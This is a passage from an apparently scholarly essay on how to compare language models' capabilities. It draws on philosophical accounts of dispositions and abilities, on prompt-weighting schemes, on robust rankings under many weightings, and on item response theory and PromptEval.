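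We could also set f by how often each event actually happens. The plate would then be more fragile in a restaurant kitchen where staff rinse everything in boiling water, and the cup would be more fragile at a picnic. This is useful to someone buying crockery, but it is an odd account of fragility, because carrying the two objects outdoors would reverse their order without changing either of them. Vetter insists that the relevant proportion should not depend on where a vase is standing or how it is packed.

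Her varied sample avoids that dependence, but it doesn't settle which object is more fragile. Suppose we give each factor we vary three values. Varying the height, surface and angle of a fall makes 27 falls, and varying the speed of pouring and the starting temperature of the crockery makes 9 cases of boiling water. Falls are then 75% of the sample, and the cup is more fragile because it breaks in 60% of cases and the plate in 10%. Someone who knows more about ceramics might also vary the amount of water and the surface under the crockery, which makes 81 cases of boiling water. Falls are then 25% of the sample, and the plate is more fragile because it breaks in 30% of cases and the cup in 20%.

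Vetter accepts that there may be no single best sample. She requires only that reasonable samples give roughly the same results where we have firm intuitions. Most people probably have no firm intuition about the cup and the plate, so her account can leave their order open, which seems right. It still settles some comparisons. A thin glass bowl that breaks in 90% of the falls and 60% of the boiling-water cases is more fragile than either the cup or the plate, whatever f is.

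Measuring the two kinds of stress in a common unit would not help either. A 300-gram cup lands with about 1.5 joules of energy after falling half a metre, while warming a plate of the same weight by 80 degrees takes nearly 20,000 joules. If we ranked objects by the least energy that breaks them, almost anything that breaks in a fall would count as more fragile than almost anything that cracks in hot water. The ranking would mostly reflect how much more energy heating involves than falling, rather than any difference between cups and plates.

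### Abilities and success

Jaster gives a similar account of abilities. On her view, a person can do something if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if she hits it in enough of the situations in which she intends to. A hopeless player who hits it once by luck lacks the ability, much as the block that breaks in one freak fall isn't fragile.

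The proportion covers possible situations as well as actual ones. Jaster calls it the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a track record, which is the proportion of successes among a person's actual attempts. A track record is evidence of the modal success rate, but a run of luck can make the record misleading.

She thinks it plausible, but not certain, that dispositions have the same structure, with a stimulus in place of the intention. Abilities also require the response to count as a success. Sugar dissolves in nearly all situations where someone puts it in water, but it would be odd to say that sugar has the *ability* to dissolve. A toaster does have the ability to toast bread, because its designers made it to do that.

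Which situations are relevant depends on the context. A dancer with a broken leg still has the general ability to dance, because her leg is healthy in many of the situations relevant to that ability. She lacks the specific ability to dance now, because her leg is broken in every situation relevant to that one. The proportion can also be undefined. A patient in a coma can't intend to raise her arm, so if she is in a coma in every relevant situation, she intends to raise it in none of them, and the proportion would be zero divided by zero. Jaster concludes that the patient lacks the ability, because a proportion that doesn't exist can't be sufficiently high.

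Jaster also allows for the quality of a performance. Reliability, R, is the proportion of the relevant situations in which the person manages to do the thing at all. Achievement, A, measures how well she does it, from 0 for a failure to 1 for an ideal performance. Jaster usually takes the average, but she notes that a pianist's best performance may sometimes matter most, and an emergency doctor's worst. The overall success rate is

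SR = mR + nA,

where m and n are the weights that a context gives to reliability and achievement.

Suppose one pianist gets through a difficult piece in 90% of the relevant situations and plays it at a quality of 0.5 each time. Her reliability is 0.9 and her average achievement, counting failures as zero, is 0.45. A second pianist gets through it in only 60% of situations but plays at a quality of 0.9, so her reliability is 0.6 and her average achievement is 0.54. With equal weights the first pianist is better, and the second is better only if achievement counts more than three and a third times as much as reliability. Jaster offers the formula as a toy model and lets the context set the weights m and n. A concert promoter who can't risk a breakdown on stage may therefore rank the two pianists differently from a record producer who can ask for another take.

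## Which prompts count, and how much should each weigh?

Two people who compare language models may need to weight prompts differently. On the proportional analysis, one model is more capable than another at a task if it would succeed on a larger proportion of prompts. But this has no definite meaning until someone specifies which prompts count and how much weight each one gets. Neither mathematics nor a rule of counting every prompt once determines the weights. A user's purpose can determine them, but "more capable" then means more capable for that purpose.

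### From falls to prompts

| | Fragility | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a glass | a model |
| What stays fixed | its molecular structure | its parameters, the numbers that training sets |
| Stimulus condition | being dropped | being given the task |
| C-case | one specific fall | one specific prompt |
| Manifestation | breaking | succeeding |

A prompt here is the complete text the model receives, with the item already inserted in the template. In *Proportional dispositional predicates*, Gasparri (2021) describes a porcelain dish that is fragile in a New York drawer partly because of what would happen if someone dropped it in Paris. Prompts can vary just as widely while the model's parameters stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it produces a different object rather than another C-case.

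Some parts of a set-up could count as either part of the prompt or part of the object being tested. For example, a company may sell a model with hidden instructions that precede every user's prompt. A tester can compare products by treating those instructions as part of each product, or compare the models inside the products by varying the instructions.

"Being given the task" also covers very different events, such as getting a five-word question or a page of instructions. Vetter raises the same difficulty for fragility. She defines "being stressed" as undergoing anything that may make a fragile thing break, and points out that "it would break if stressed" gives no kind of stress priority over the others. Likewise, "it would succeed if given the task" doesn't specify how much each prompt counts.

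### Infinitely many prompts

If there is no limit on length, there are infinitely many prompts. They can be put in a list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order, but they can't all have the same weight, because the weights have to sum to one. If each prompt had a weight of one in a million, the first two million would already add up to two. Any other positive weight, however small, would also give a total above one after enough prompts, and a weight of zero for every prompt would give a total of zero.

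We could go down a list of every possible prompt and see what proportion of successes each model settles at, but that proportion depends on the order of the list. Suppose one model succeeds only on prompts that end in a question mark, and another succeeds only on the rest. If the two kinds of prompt alternate, both models settle at 50%. If we instead repeat a pattern of two prompts with question marks followed by one without, the first model settles at 67% and the second at 33%. Both lists contain every prompt exactly once, because there are infinitely many prompts of each kind.

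Real models accept only a limited length of text, so the number of usable prompts is finite. Equal weights are therefore possible, but they are not much use. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts, so nearly all the weight would fall on prompts close to the maximum length.

Spreading the weight evenly over lengths instead of texts doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one way to spread something evenly. In a classic example from 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is that long when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. If we choose the midpoint's distance from the centre evenly, the probability is 1/2. If we choose the midpoint evenly over the disc, it is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area. If we choose the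 chord's two ends evenly around the circle, it is 1/3.

The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose the prompts in the terse/detailed example have 1 to 63 words, and those with up to 15 words are terse. If every length has the same weight, terse prompts get 24% of the weight and B leads by 77.6 to 59.5. If we instead group the lengths into ranges that double in size (1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 words) and give each range the same weight, terse prompts get 67% of the weight and A leads by 76.7 to 73.3.

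### Giving simple cases more weight

Equal weights fail for an infinite set, so some cases have to count for more than others. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) presents the best-known attempt to choose weights without reference to anyone's purpose. It defines a machine's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in all computable environments where it could act and receive rewards. An environment μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, and the weights shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

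The length of a program depends on the reference machine chosen to run it. Changing the machine changes each weight by at most a constant factor, but even a small factor can reverse a ranking. In the terse/detailed example, moving from 50% to 80% terse prompts multiplies the weight on terse prompts by 1.6 and the weight on detailed prompts by 0.4, which is enough to put A ahead.

*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change the order of two agents, but reports that the order of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. It also describes the measure as free of subjective criteria. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead calls the measure, which Hutter helped devise, entirely subjective.

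Weighting by simplicity has odd results even if everyone agrees on the machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A similar rule for prompts would probably give terse prompts more weight, and so favour model A, even if nobody wanted to use terse prompts.

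### One prompt or two?

A tester with a short list of prompts can weight them equally, but the result depends on what counts as one prompt. Suppose every terse template gives the terse success rates from the terse/detailed example, and every detailed template gives the detailed ones. If the tester starts with three of each and then adds three paraphrases of the terse templates, the terse share of the total weight rises from one half to two thirds.

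| Templates | Weight on terse prompts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 terse, 3 detailed | 50% | 70 | 75 |
| 6 terse, 3 detailed | 67% | 76.7 | 73.3 |

If a tester adds templates that differ from the old ones only by a comma, they are arguably counting the same prompts twice. But in the rhyming task, replacing a comma with a dash reversed the order of two OpenAI models, so there is also a case for counting the two versions separately.

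*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes that near-duplicates should share their weight. The paper discusses the tasks in a benchmark, but the method also works for prompts. The tester chooses a measure of distance between prompts. A formula then assigns weights so that very similar prompts get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the weights of prompts far from it. If the paraphrases are close to the old terse templates and far from the detailed ones, the detailed templates keep about half the weight and B stays ahead.

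However, no way of sharing weight among similar prompts is perfect. A test might have one detailed prompt and three nearly identical terse ones. If the terse prompts are equally far apart, it seems fair to give the detailed prompt 1/2 and each terse prompt 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems fair to give those two 1/8 each and the third 1/4. But if all three are similar enough, the two arrangements barely differ, while the weights still differ a lot. Berriaud and Wattenhofer avoid such jumps by letting a new near-duplicate take some weight from other prompts in its neighbourhood, and the tester has to choose the neighbourhood's size.

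The bigger choice is the measure of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the tester. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compares two candidates. One treats two items as similar if their texts have similar meanings, and the other treats them as similar if the same models get them right. The two measures were significantly linked on only one of four benchmarks, a test of news summaries.

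On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, items had similar results when people had given similar reasons for a model's mistakes, such as being unable to do arithmetic. Similarity between the texts did not predict similar results. Two items on unrelated topics may therefore test nearly the same thing. Measuring the distance between items by models' results would detect this, but adding a new model to the leaderboard would then change the distances and therefore the weights. That could reverse the order of two models already on it.

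### Prompts that work only sometimes

A model's output can vary between tries, so success on a prompt is often a matter of probability. In an example separate from the terse and detailed prompts, A has a 60% chance of success on each of ten prompts, while B always succeeds on seven of them and always fails on the other three.

B has the higher average, 70% to A's 60%. But A is more likely than not to succeed on ten prompts, while B is on only seven. Even so, A would beat B in only about 17% of tests, because B always gets exactly seven right and A would need at least eight.

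The average corresponds to Vetter's method of counting complete histories. The other count corresponds to Manley and Wasserman's suggestion of replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter objects to that suggestion because a thing with a high chance of breaking in many cases is, strictly speaking, disposed to have a high chance of breaking, which is not quite the same as being disposed to break. For language models, the better way to count depends on how many tries the user gets. The table assumes that tries are independent.

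| How the user works | A succeeds on | B succeeds on |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once | 60% | 70% |
| Asks 101 times and takes the majority answer | about 98% | 70% |
| Asks 5 times and can recognise a correct answer | about 99% | 70% |

Someone who asks once should choose B. A programmer who can run each answer to see whether it works should choose A, because extra tries don't help B with the three prompts on which it always fails.

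### Five weightings

Several weightings are in use or have obvious uses, and they measure different things.

| Weighting | What the score measures | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | how often the model succeeds for its present users | a company checking an existing service |
| A deployer's expected use | how often it would succeed in a planned product | a buyer such as the help desk |
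| Equal weight on a fixed list | success on that list | a leaderboard whose results others must be able to repeat |
| A paraphrase generator's output | how well success survives that generator's rewording | a researcher studying sensitivity to wording |
| A hostile user's choice | success when someone is trying to make the model fail | a bank with a public chatbot |

People adapt their prompts to the model they have, so weighting prompts by real use, which seems the most natural choice, gives each model its own weighting. Model A's users may learn to keep their questions short, while model B's learn to add instructions. Comparing the models' success rates in use is therefore closer to comparing their best scores than to giving both the same test.

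A deployer has to predict future prompts, and it is not obvious which past prompts to learn from. Suppose the help desk wants to know the chance that A will answer a new employee's terse question about a refund. A might succeed on 90% of terse questions, 75% of new employees' questions and 60% of questions about refunds. Counting only questions that fit all three categories leaves fewer past cases, and matching on more details would eventually leave only the question itself.

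Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem, although statistics can't solve it for a single case. This helps the deployer, who mostly needs to know how a model will do over thousands of questions.

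Giving every prompt template in a fixed list equal weight allows more than one kind of score. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's success rate on every template in a given pool. On MMLU, they could do this accurately for 100 templates with about as many evaluations as testing two in full. They suggest using the median template for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user with no experience writing prompts. These interpretations depend on the pool, since the 95th percentile won't show what an expert could achieve if the pool contains nothing an expert would write.

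A paraphrase generator can produce a large pool of prompts with little effort, but its methods determine how much weight each kind of prompt gets. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write templates in three ways. It reworded an existing template, described the task and then wrote templates in a single reply, or split the description and writing across three separate calls. The single-reply method produced 56% of the valid templates for LMENTRY but only 29% of those for BIG-bench Hard. Averaging over all templates therefore gave that method about twice as much weight on LMENTRY as on BIG-bench Hard, probably unintentionally. Filtering out invalid templates also changes the weights, since the share of LMENTRY templates that were valid ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the method.

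A hostile user would look for the prompts on which each model does worst, so weighting prompts as that user would means comparing the models' worst scores. With enough time, such a user could probably find prompts on which any model fails, and every score would fall towards zero. A useful test therefore has to limit how long the user can search, and this limit is part of the weighting because it affects which prompts the user finds.

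### Weights drawn at random

Another option is to draw the weights at random. Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 random weightings of the items in each benchmark, with every possible set of weights equally likely. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the weightings, but there were almost no reversals on the news summaries.

The ANLI result mostly shows that the two models were nearly tied. For a model that gets 60% of ANLI's 1,200 test items right, a random weighting of this kind typically moves the score by about 1.4 points, which is also the standard error from sampling 1,200 items. Random weighting is therefore another form of the ordinary test for whether a difference is due to chance.

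Random weightings also reveal little about users with different needs. If half of the items involved arithmetic, the total weight on arithmetic would almost always be between 45% and 55%, while an accountant might want it close to 100%. Weightings that follow the structure of a benchmark are more informative. When Ailem and colleagues grouped items by which models got them right and weighted them by their position in the group, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

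### Should the purpose decide?

Ailem and colleagues hold that no distribution of prompts is correct for everyone, because the right one depends on each user's application. The case for this view is strong, because every attempt at a neutral weighting in this section required a further choice, such as a unit of length, a reference machine or a measure of distance, and nothing about the models gave a reason to prefer one option over another. A user's purpose can provide a reason. For example, the help desk has reason to give terse prompts 80% of the weight because 80% of the prompts its staff send are terse.

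A ranking is still a matter of fact when its purpose determines which prompts count and how much each weighs. The help desk could be wrong about what its staff type or about which model does better on such questions. It could check the first by reading a sample of the staff's questions. A developer could look at the results and then announce a purpose that suits its own model, but stating the purpose before the test prevents that.

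The main objection is that capability would then belong partly to the purpose rather than wholly to the model. David Lewis's analysis of dispositions, which Vetter quotes, requires an intrinsic property of the object that works together with the stimulus to cause the response, so a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself. But suppose the help desk's staff start writing longer questions, and the share of terse prompts falls from 80% to 40%. A led by 82 to 72 before the change, and now B leads by 76 to 66. If "more capable" means "more successful at the help desk", A is no longer the more capable model, even though neither model has changed.

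A defender of the purpose-based view can reply that the success rates are still properties of the models, since they are the same whatever anyone wants to use the models for. A still does better than B on a mixture with 80% terse prompts, but the help desk no longer needs to know this because its own mixture has changed. Similarly, someone who calls a dish fragile decides which falls to consider, but whether the dish would break in those falls depends on the dish.

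This reply seems right, but it only supports comparisons of the two models under particular weightings, not the unqualified claim that A is more capable than B. Someone who wants to make that claim without naming a purpose needs either a reason to prefer one weighting or a lead that holds under all of them.

Even a clear purpose rarely determines the exact weights. The help desk may know only that between 70% and 90% of its prompts will be terse. That is enough to choose A, which leads whenever the share is above 60%. If the help desk knew only that the share was between 50% and 70%, it could not tell which model would lead.

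## When does one model lead under every acceptable weighting?

The help desk can buy model A without knowing exactly how many of its prompts are terse, because A leads at every share from 70% to 90%. The same reasoning can rank models when people disagree about the weights. If A scores higher in every condition, it leads under any weighting. If each model is ahead in some condition, the order depends on the weights, but A may still lead under every weighting that anyone has good reason to use. If neither model leads under all of those weightings, the pair has no definite order.

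### When a new weighting can reverse the order

Take a finite condition set, and write g₁ for the gap in condition 1 (A's success rate minus B's), g₂ for the gap in condition 2, and so on. The gap between the overall scores is

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of A and B exactly when at least one gap is positive and at least one is negative. If g₁ is positive and g₂ is negative, putting all the weight on condition 1 makes G equal to g₁, so A leads, and putting it all on condition 2 makes G equal to g₂, so B leads. If no gap is negative, every term in the sum is zero or more, because weights are never negative, so B can't lead under any weighting. Likewise, if no gap is positive, A can't lead.

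The proof uses extreme weightings, but less extreme ones often have the same effect. If A leads by 20 points in one condition and never trails by more than 30 in the others, any weight above 0.6 on that condition puts A ahead.

With two conditions, there is a simple formula for the tie point. If A leads by a points in the first condition and B leads by b points in the second, the overall scores are equal when wa = (1 − w)b, which gives

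w = b / (a + b).

In the terse/detailed example, this is 30/(20 + 30) = 0.6, as before.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the same result for any index that is a weighted sum. They apply it to the United Nations' Human Development Index in its pre-2010 form, a plain average of a country's scores for health, education and standard of living. These are the figures for four countries in 2004:

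| | Health | Education | Standard of living | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Sweden | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 0.882 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Australia leads Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland leads Canada by the same amount. No weighting could put Sweden ahead of Australia, because Australia scores higher in every column. Canada would overtake Ireland if health counted for more than about 43% of the index and the other two parts shared the rest equally. The size of a lead in the average score therefore doesn't show whether a different weighting could reverse it.

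A model that leads in every condition also keeps its lead when the scores are converted to another scale. When each model leads in some conditions, the choice of scale can change which one has the higher average. Suppose one model scores 99% and 50% in two conditions, and another scores 90% and 62%. The second model has the higher average, 76% to 74.5%. But a tester might want the step from 90% to 99% to count for more than a nine-point step in the middle of the scale. A common way to do this is to average the logarithm of the odds of success, which puts the first model ahead by 2.30 to 1.34.

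### A range of acceptable weightings

A single condition that nobody cares about can prevent a model from leading under every weighting. A less demanding test is to decide which weightings are acceptable and call A definitely ahead if it leads under all of them. In the terse/detailed example, A's lead is 50w − 30 points, where w is the weight on terse prompts.

| Acceptable weights on terse prompts | A's lead at the lowest | A's lead at the highest | Result |
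|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.9 | 2.5 | 15 | A definitely ahead |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | −10 | 10 | no definite order |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | −25 | −5 | B definitely ahead |

We only need to check the two ends of each range, because A's lead changes linearly between them. A similar check works for larger sets of conditions if the limits on the weights are linear, such as "at least 20% on terse prompts" or "no more on detailed prompts than on terse ones". The acceptable weightings then form a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and every weighting in the shape is a mixture of the corner weightings. A's lead under a mixture is the same mixture of its leads at the corners, so if A leads at every corner, it leads under every acceptable weighting.

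For example, let us add a third condition, prompts with worked examples, in which A leads by 15 points. Several buyers agree only that detailed prompts should have 10% to 30% of the weight and that each of the other two kinds should have at least 20%. This leaves infinitely many weightings but only four corners:

| Terse | Detailed | With worked examples | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 14 |
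| 20% | 10% | 70% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 4 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.5 |

A leads under every acceptable weighting, so the buyers don't have to settle their remaining differences over the weights. If they allowed detailed prompts up to 40% of the weight, the acceptable weightings would include 20% terse, 40% detailed and 40% with worked examples. A trails by two points under that weighting, so neither model would lead under all of them.

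*BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random weightings of six benchmarks. The top model changed in 12% of them when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they varied widely. These changes prove that the leader doesn't lead under every weighting. If the top model had never changed, the corners would still need to be checked, because random weightings may miss them.

Some models do lead under every weighting in a limited set. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) compares models on adding logging statements to programs, using a score with several weighted parts. Gemini-3.1-Pro ranked first in every programming language under all 512 combinations of weights tested, but the order of closely matched mid-ranked models depended on the weights. If the score is a plain weighted sum, Gemini also leads under every weighted average of those 512 weightings.

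### How much disagreement a lead can survive

Foster and colleagues also measure how far people can move from a preferred weighting before a lead disappears. They mix the preferred weighting with a share of any other weighting, however extreme. The largest share that a lead can survive is

lead under the preferred weighting / (that lead + the largest deficit under any weighting).

With 80% terse prompts, A leads by 10 points. Its largest deficit is 30 points, when all prompts are detailed. A therefore keeps its lead until detailed prompts replace 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of the mix. As a check, replacing a quarter of the mix lowers the terse share from 80% to 60%, where the models tie. B's lead is more secure at the software firm, where 10% of prompts are terse. B leads there by 25 points, and its largest deficit is 20 points, when all prompts are terse, so it keeps its lead until terse prompts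 replace 56% of the mix.

In the 2004 development data for 177 countries, one country scored at least as high as the other on all three parts in 69.7% of pairs. Among the top ten countries, this held for only four of 45 pairs. One candidate is thus most likely to lead in every condition when the candidates are far apart, and a buyer choosing between the best few models is likely to find many pairs in which neither model does.

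In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) narrow the set of weightings by assuming that people have agreed on a minimum and maximum weight for each part of an index. Even so, in an earlier version of the paper, Seth and McGillivray (2016) found that more than two thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold under all the alternative weights.

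### Pairs that stay unranked

Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, uses the same rule. The word "tall" can be made precise in many acceptable ways, such as "over 180 centimetres" or "over 185 centimetres". On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If each acceptable weighting is one way to make "more capable" precise, "A is more capable than B" is true when the acceptable weights on terse prompts run from 0.65 to 0.9, and neither true nor false when they run from 0.4 to 0.8.

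Suppose a third model, C, scores 75% on terse prompts and 70% on detailed ones. A beats C when terse prompts have more than 57% of the weight, and B beats C when they have less than 67%. At least one of them therefore beats C under any weighting, even though neither beats C under all weightings. A buyer can rule out C without deciding between A and B.

"Acceptable" is also vague, which is a more serious difficulty. If a weight of 0.65 on terse prompts is acceptable, it is hard to see why 0.64 would not be. Repeating this reasoning a few more times lowers the weight to 0.6, where A's lead disappears.

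The economist Amartya Sen has long defended rankings that leave some pairs unranked. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes one such ranking, which he calls the dominance partial ordering. One life has a higher standard of living than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else valuable. When each life has more of something than the other, this rule doesn't rank them, and Sen says we then need to consider how important the different things are.

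We may be able to compare models without exact weights. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a range of assumptions between being able to compare different people's welfare fully and not being able to compare it at all. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that we can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match each person's welfare exactly with everyone else's. As Foster and colleagues explain, Sen's method works like a set of acceptable weightings, each of which converts people's gains and losses into a common unit. A comparison stands if it comes out the same way under all of them.

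Sen adds that rather limited comparability is often enough for a definite decision. When it isn't, and neither model is definitely ahead, a buyer who has to choose needs some other reason, such as price. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, argues for allowing theories of choice to leave some pairs unranked.

Treating an unranked pair as a tie would be a mistake. Suppose a new version of A scores one point higher on both kinds of prompt, 91% and 51%, so it is better than the old version under any weighting. If the old version were tied with B, the new version would have to rank above B. But B still leads by 29 points on detailed prompts, so B and the new version remain unranked unless we limit the weightings.

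### A lead at every quantile

Some testers compare models by quantiles, such as the median or the 5th percentile of their scores over many templates. One model can lead at every quantile and still trail on some templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Model B | 55% | 75% | 55% | 75% |

A's lowest and highest scores are both higher than B's. But B leads by 15 points on template 2. By the tie-point formula, B leads overall whenever template 1 has less than 15/40, or 37.5%, of the weight. With 25% on template 1, for example, B leads 70 to 65.

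Sorting the scores separates them from their templates. A's lower score comes from template 2 and B's from template 1, so comparing those scores compares the models on different prompts. The reverse inference is valid because if A leads on every template, it reaches any given score on at least as many templates as B does, so B can't be ahead at any quantile.

Quantiles are still informative for a user who is equally likely to get any of the templates. Such a user is at least as likely to reach any given success rate with A as with B. A user who mostly writes prompts like template 2 should choose B.

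### One ability and many prompts

There is a well-known theory on which reversals can't happen, except by chance. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates how able the test takers are and how hard the items are. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

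The probability of a correct answer is 50% when a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A language model with an ability of 2 therefore leads one with an ability of 1 by 88% to 73% on an item of difficulty 0, and by 27% to 12% on an item of difficulty 3.

A common extension multiplies θ − b by a positive number called the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply success rises with ability. Discrimination changes the size of the gap between two models from item to item, but the more able model still has a higher chance of success on every item. Its average is therefore higher in every condition, and it leads under every weighting. The same argument holds for any formula with a single ability that raises the chance of success on every item.

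If chance can't explain a reversal, one of these assumptions is wrong. In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, for example, changing "excludes" to "lacks" turned a wide lead for one Flan-T5 model into a wide lead for the other. A single ability that helps with both wordings could not produce that result.

Success may depend on a second ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that multidimensional versions of the theory replace each item's curve with a surface over two or more abilities. Terse prompts might depend mainly on guessing what the user wants, and detailed ones on following long instructions. If A is better at the first and B at the second, their ranking can reverse between the two kinds of prompt. A model that is better at both still leads on every item, as long as more of either ability never lowers the chance of success.

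The reversal could also come from how one model handles one wording, perhaps because "lacks" was rare in its training data. New prompts can help distinguish these explanations, because a second ability should produce similar reversals on other prompts that need it, while a quirk about one word should not.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives each language model a separate ability for each benchmark domain, so two language models can swap ranks between domains but not within one. A statistical model with a separate ability for each prompt condition would fit any reversal, but by itself it would not predict which language model leads in a new condition.

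Other applications rule out reversals by assumption. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) assumes that a text has the same underlying quality under every rewording of the judge's instructions. Each rewording has its own discrimination and difficulty, so it can raise, lower or stretch the ratings, but it can't reverse the expected order of two texts if its discrimination is positive. A model of this kind treats any reversals as noise, so checking whether they happen requires looking at the ratings themselves.

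Even if a single ability fits the results well, that is limited evidence about new prompts. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers usually estimate both ability and difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. Two items can then get the same difficulty estimate but require different skills, and the estimates shift when testers add or remove other systems. Voudouris and colleagues want an account of what makes a task hard that doesn't depend on this table, though they don't reject item response theory itself. Such an account would also give testers a reason to expect the same order of models on items they have not tried.

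### What PromptEval can establish

PromptEval, Maia Polo and colleagues' method for estimating scores over many templates, uses the Rasch formula for a different purpose. It applies the formula to one language model at a time, where θ is how well a template works with that language model and b is the difficulty of an item.

The tester runs a small sample of the template-item pairs, chosen so that each template and each item is tried about equally often. The tester then fits the formula to the results to predict the probability of success on every skipped pair. A template's estimated score combines its observed results with these predictions. The more accurate versions also use features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons or a numerical summary of its text. On BIG-bench Hard, 200 answers, about 1.15% of all pairs, were generally enough to estimate the median well, but the highest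 and lowest quantiles need more.

PromptEval fits each language model separately, so it doesn't assume that the same templates suit all of them, and it can detect reversals. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated score of every template approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and items grow. The proof assumes that the formula is correct. In the Rasch version, this means that a template that works better for one item works better for all of them.

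Their main experiments, however, sort the estimated and true scores before comparing them. The results show that the quantiles are accurate, but even accurate quantiles don't determine which model leads on a given template, as in the example with 80% and 60%. To find out which model leads, a tester should compare the two models' estimates template by template and calculate the uncertainty of each gap. Any conclusion also applies only to the chosen pool of templates, since a model that leads on 100 templates could trail on another.

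Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average over the 57 subjects with every template, so it leads the other 14 models under every weighting of those templates. It does so despite strong interactions between model and template, since the templates that worked best varied widely from model to model. Within a single subject, a typical model's scores with its best and worst templates were about ten points apart, so the leader may be different for someone who cares about only one subject.

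The order was less stable in another of their experiments, which compared four models of similar ability. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers under 100 versions of its instructions, and the ranking changed under 36% of them.

### Too little evidence or no definite order

A pair can also be unranked because the tester has too little data. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares five older models, from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4, using about 55,000 human choices between pairs of answers. For each prompt length, it calculates the range of ranks each model could plausibly have. The ranges are narrow for short prompts and wider for long ones, so the order is more certain for short prompts. More comparisons could narrow the ranges, but they would not rank the pair in the terse/detailed example, where we already know the success rates exactly.

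To show that A leads in every condition, a tester only needs each lead to pass at the 5% level, however many conditions there are, as in the test for a reversal. But a single close condition among 100 can prevent a positive result. When only some weightings are acceptable, the tester can instead test A's lead at the corners of the acceptable set, which may be easier because each corner can combine data from several conditions.

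Reporting results under many weightings also makes a benchmark easier to exploit, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* If a leaderboard uses one weighting and announces only new records, developers learn little about its hidden questions. With many weightings, many more submissions can be best under at least one of them, and developers learn something from each of these results. For k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, such as tasks, the test size needed in the worst case grows in proportion to log k. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the required size can grow as fast as √k.

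Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks on four benchmarks, using programs that send each prompt to one of two existing models. When the leaderboard revealed each submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard revealed only new record averages, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development has this effect, but a tester who publishes scores for many conditions has good reason to hold back some questions and check the leader on those.

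## Is a capability something other than average success over prompts?

Even a reversal too large for chance to explain may not be a reversal in capability. A person who can add may still give a wrong answer to an oddly phrased sum, and some philosophers and AI researchers think language models are similar. On their accounts, the wording of a prompt can change how well a model does without changing what it can do. This is convincing when a model has plainly misread its instructions. But to rank models by capability, someone still has to decide which wordings show a model's real capability and, when a task can be hard in more than one way, how much weight to give each kind of difficulty.

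### Failing at something one can do

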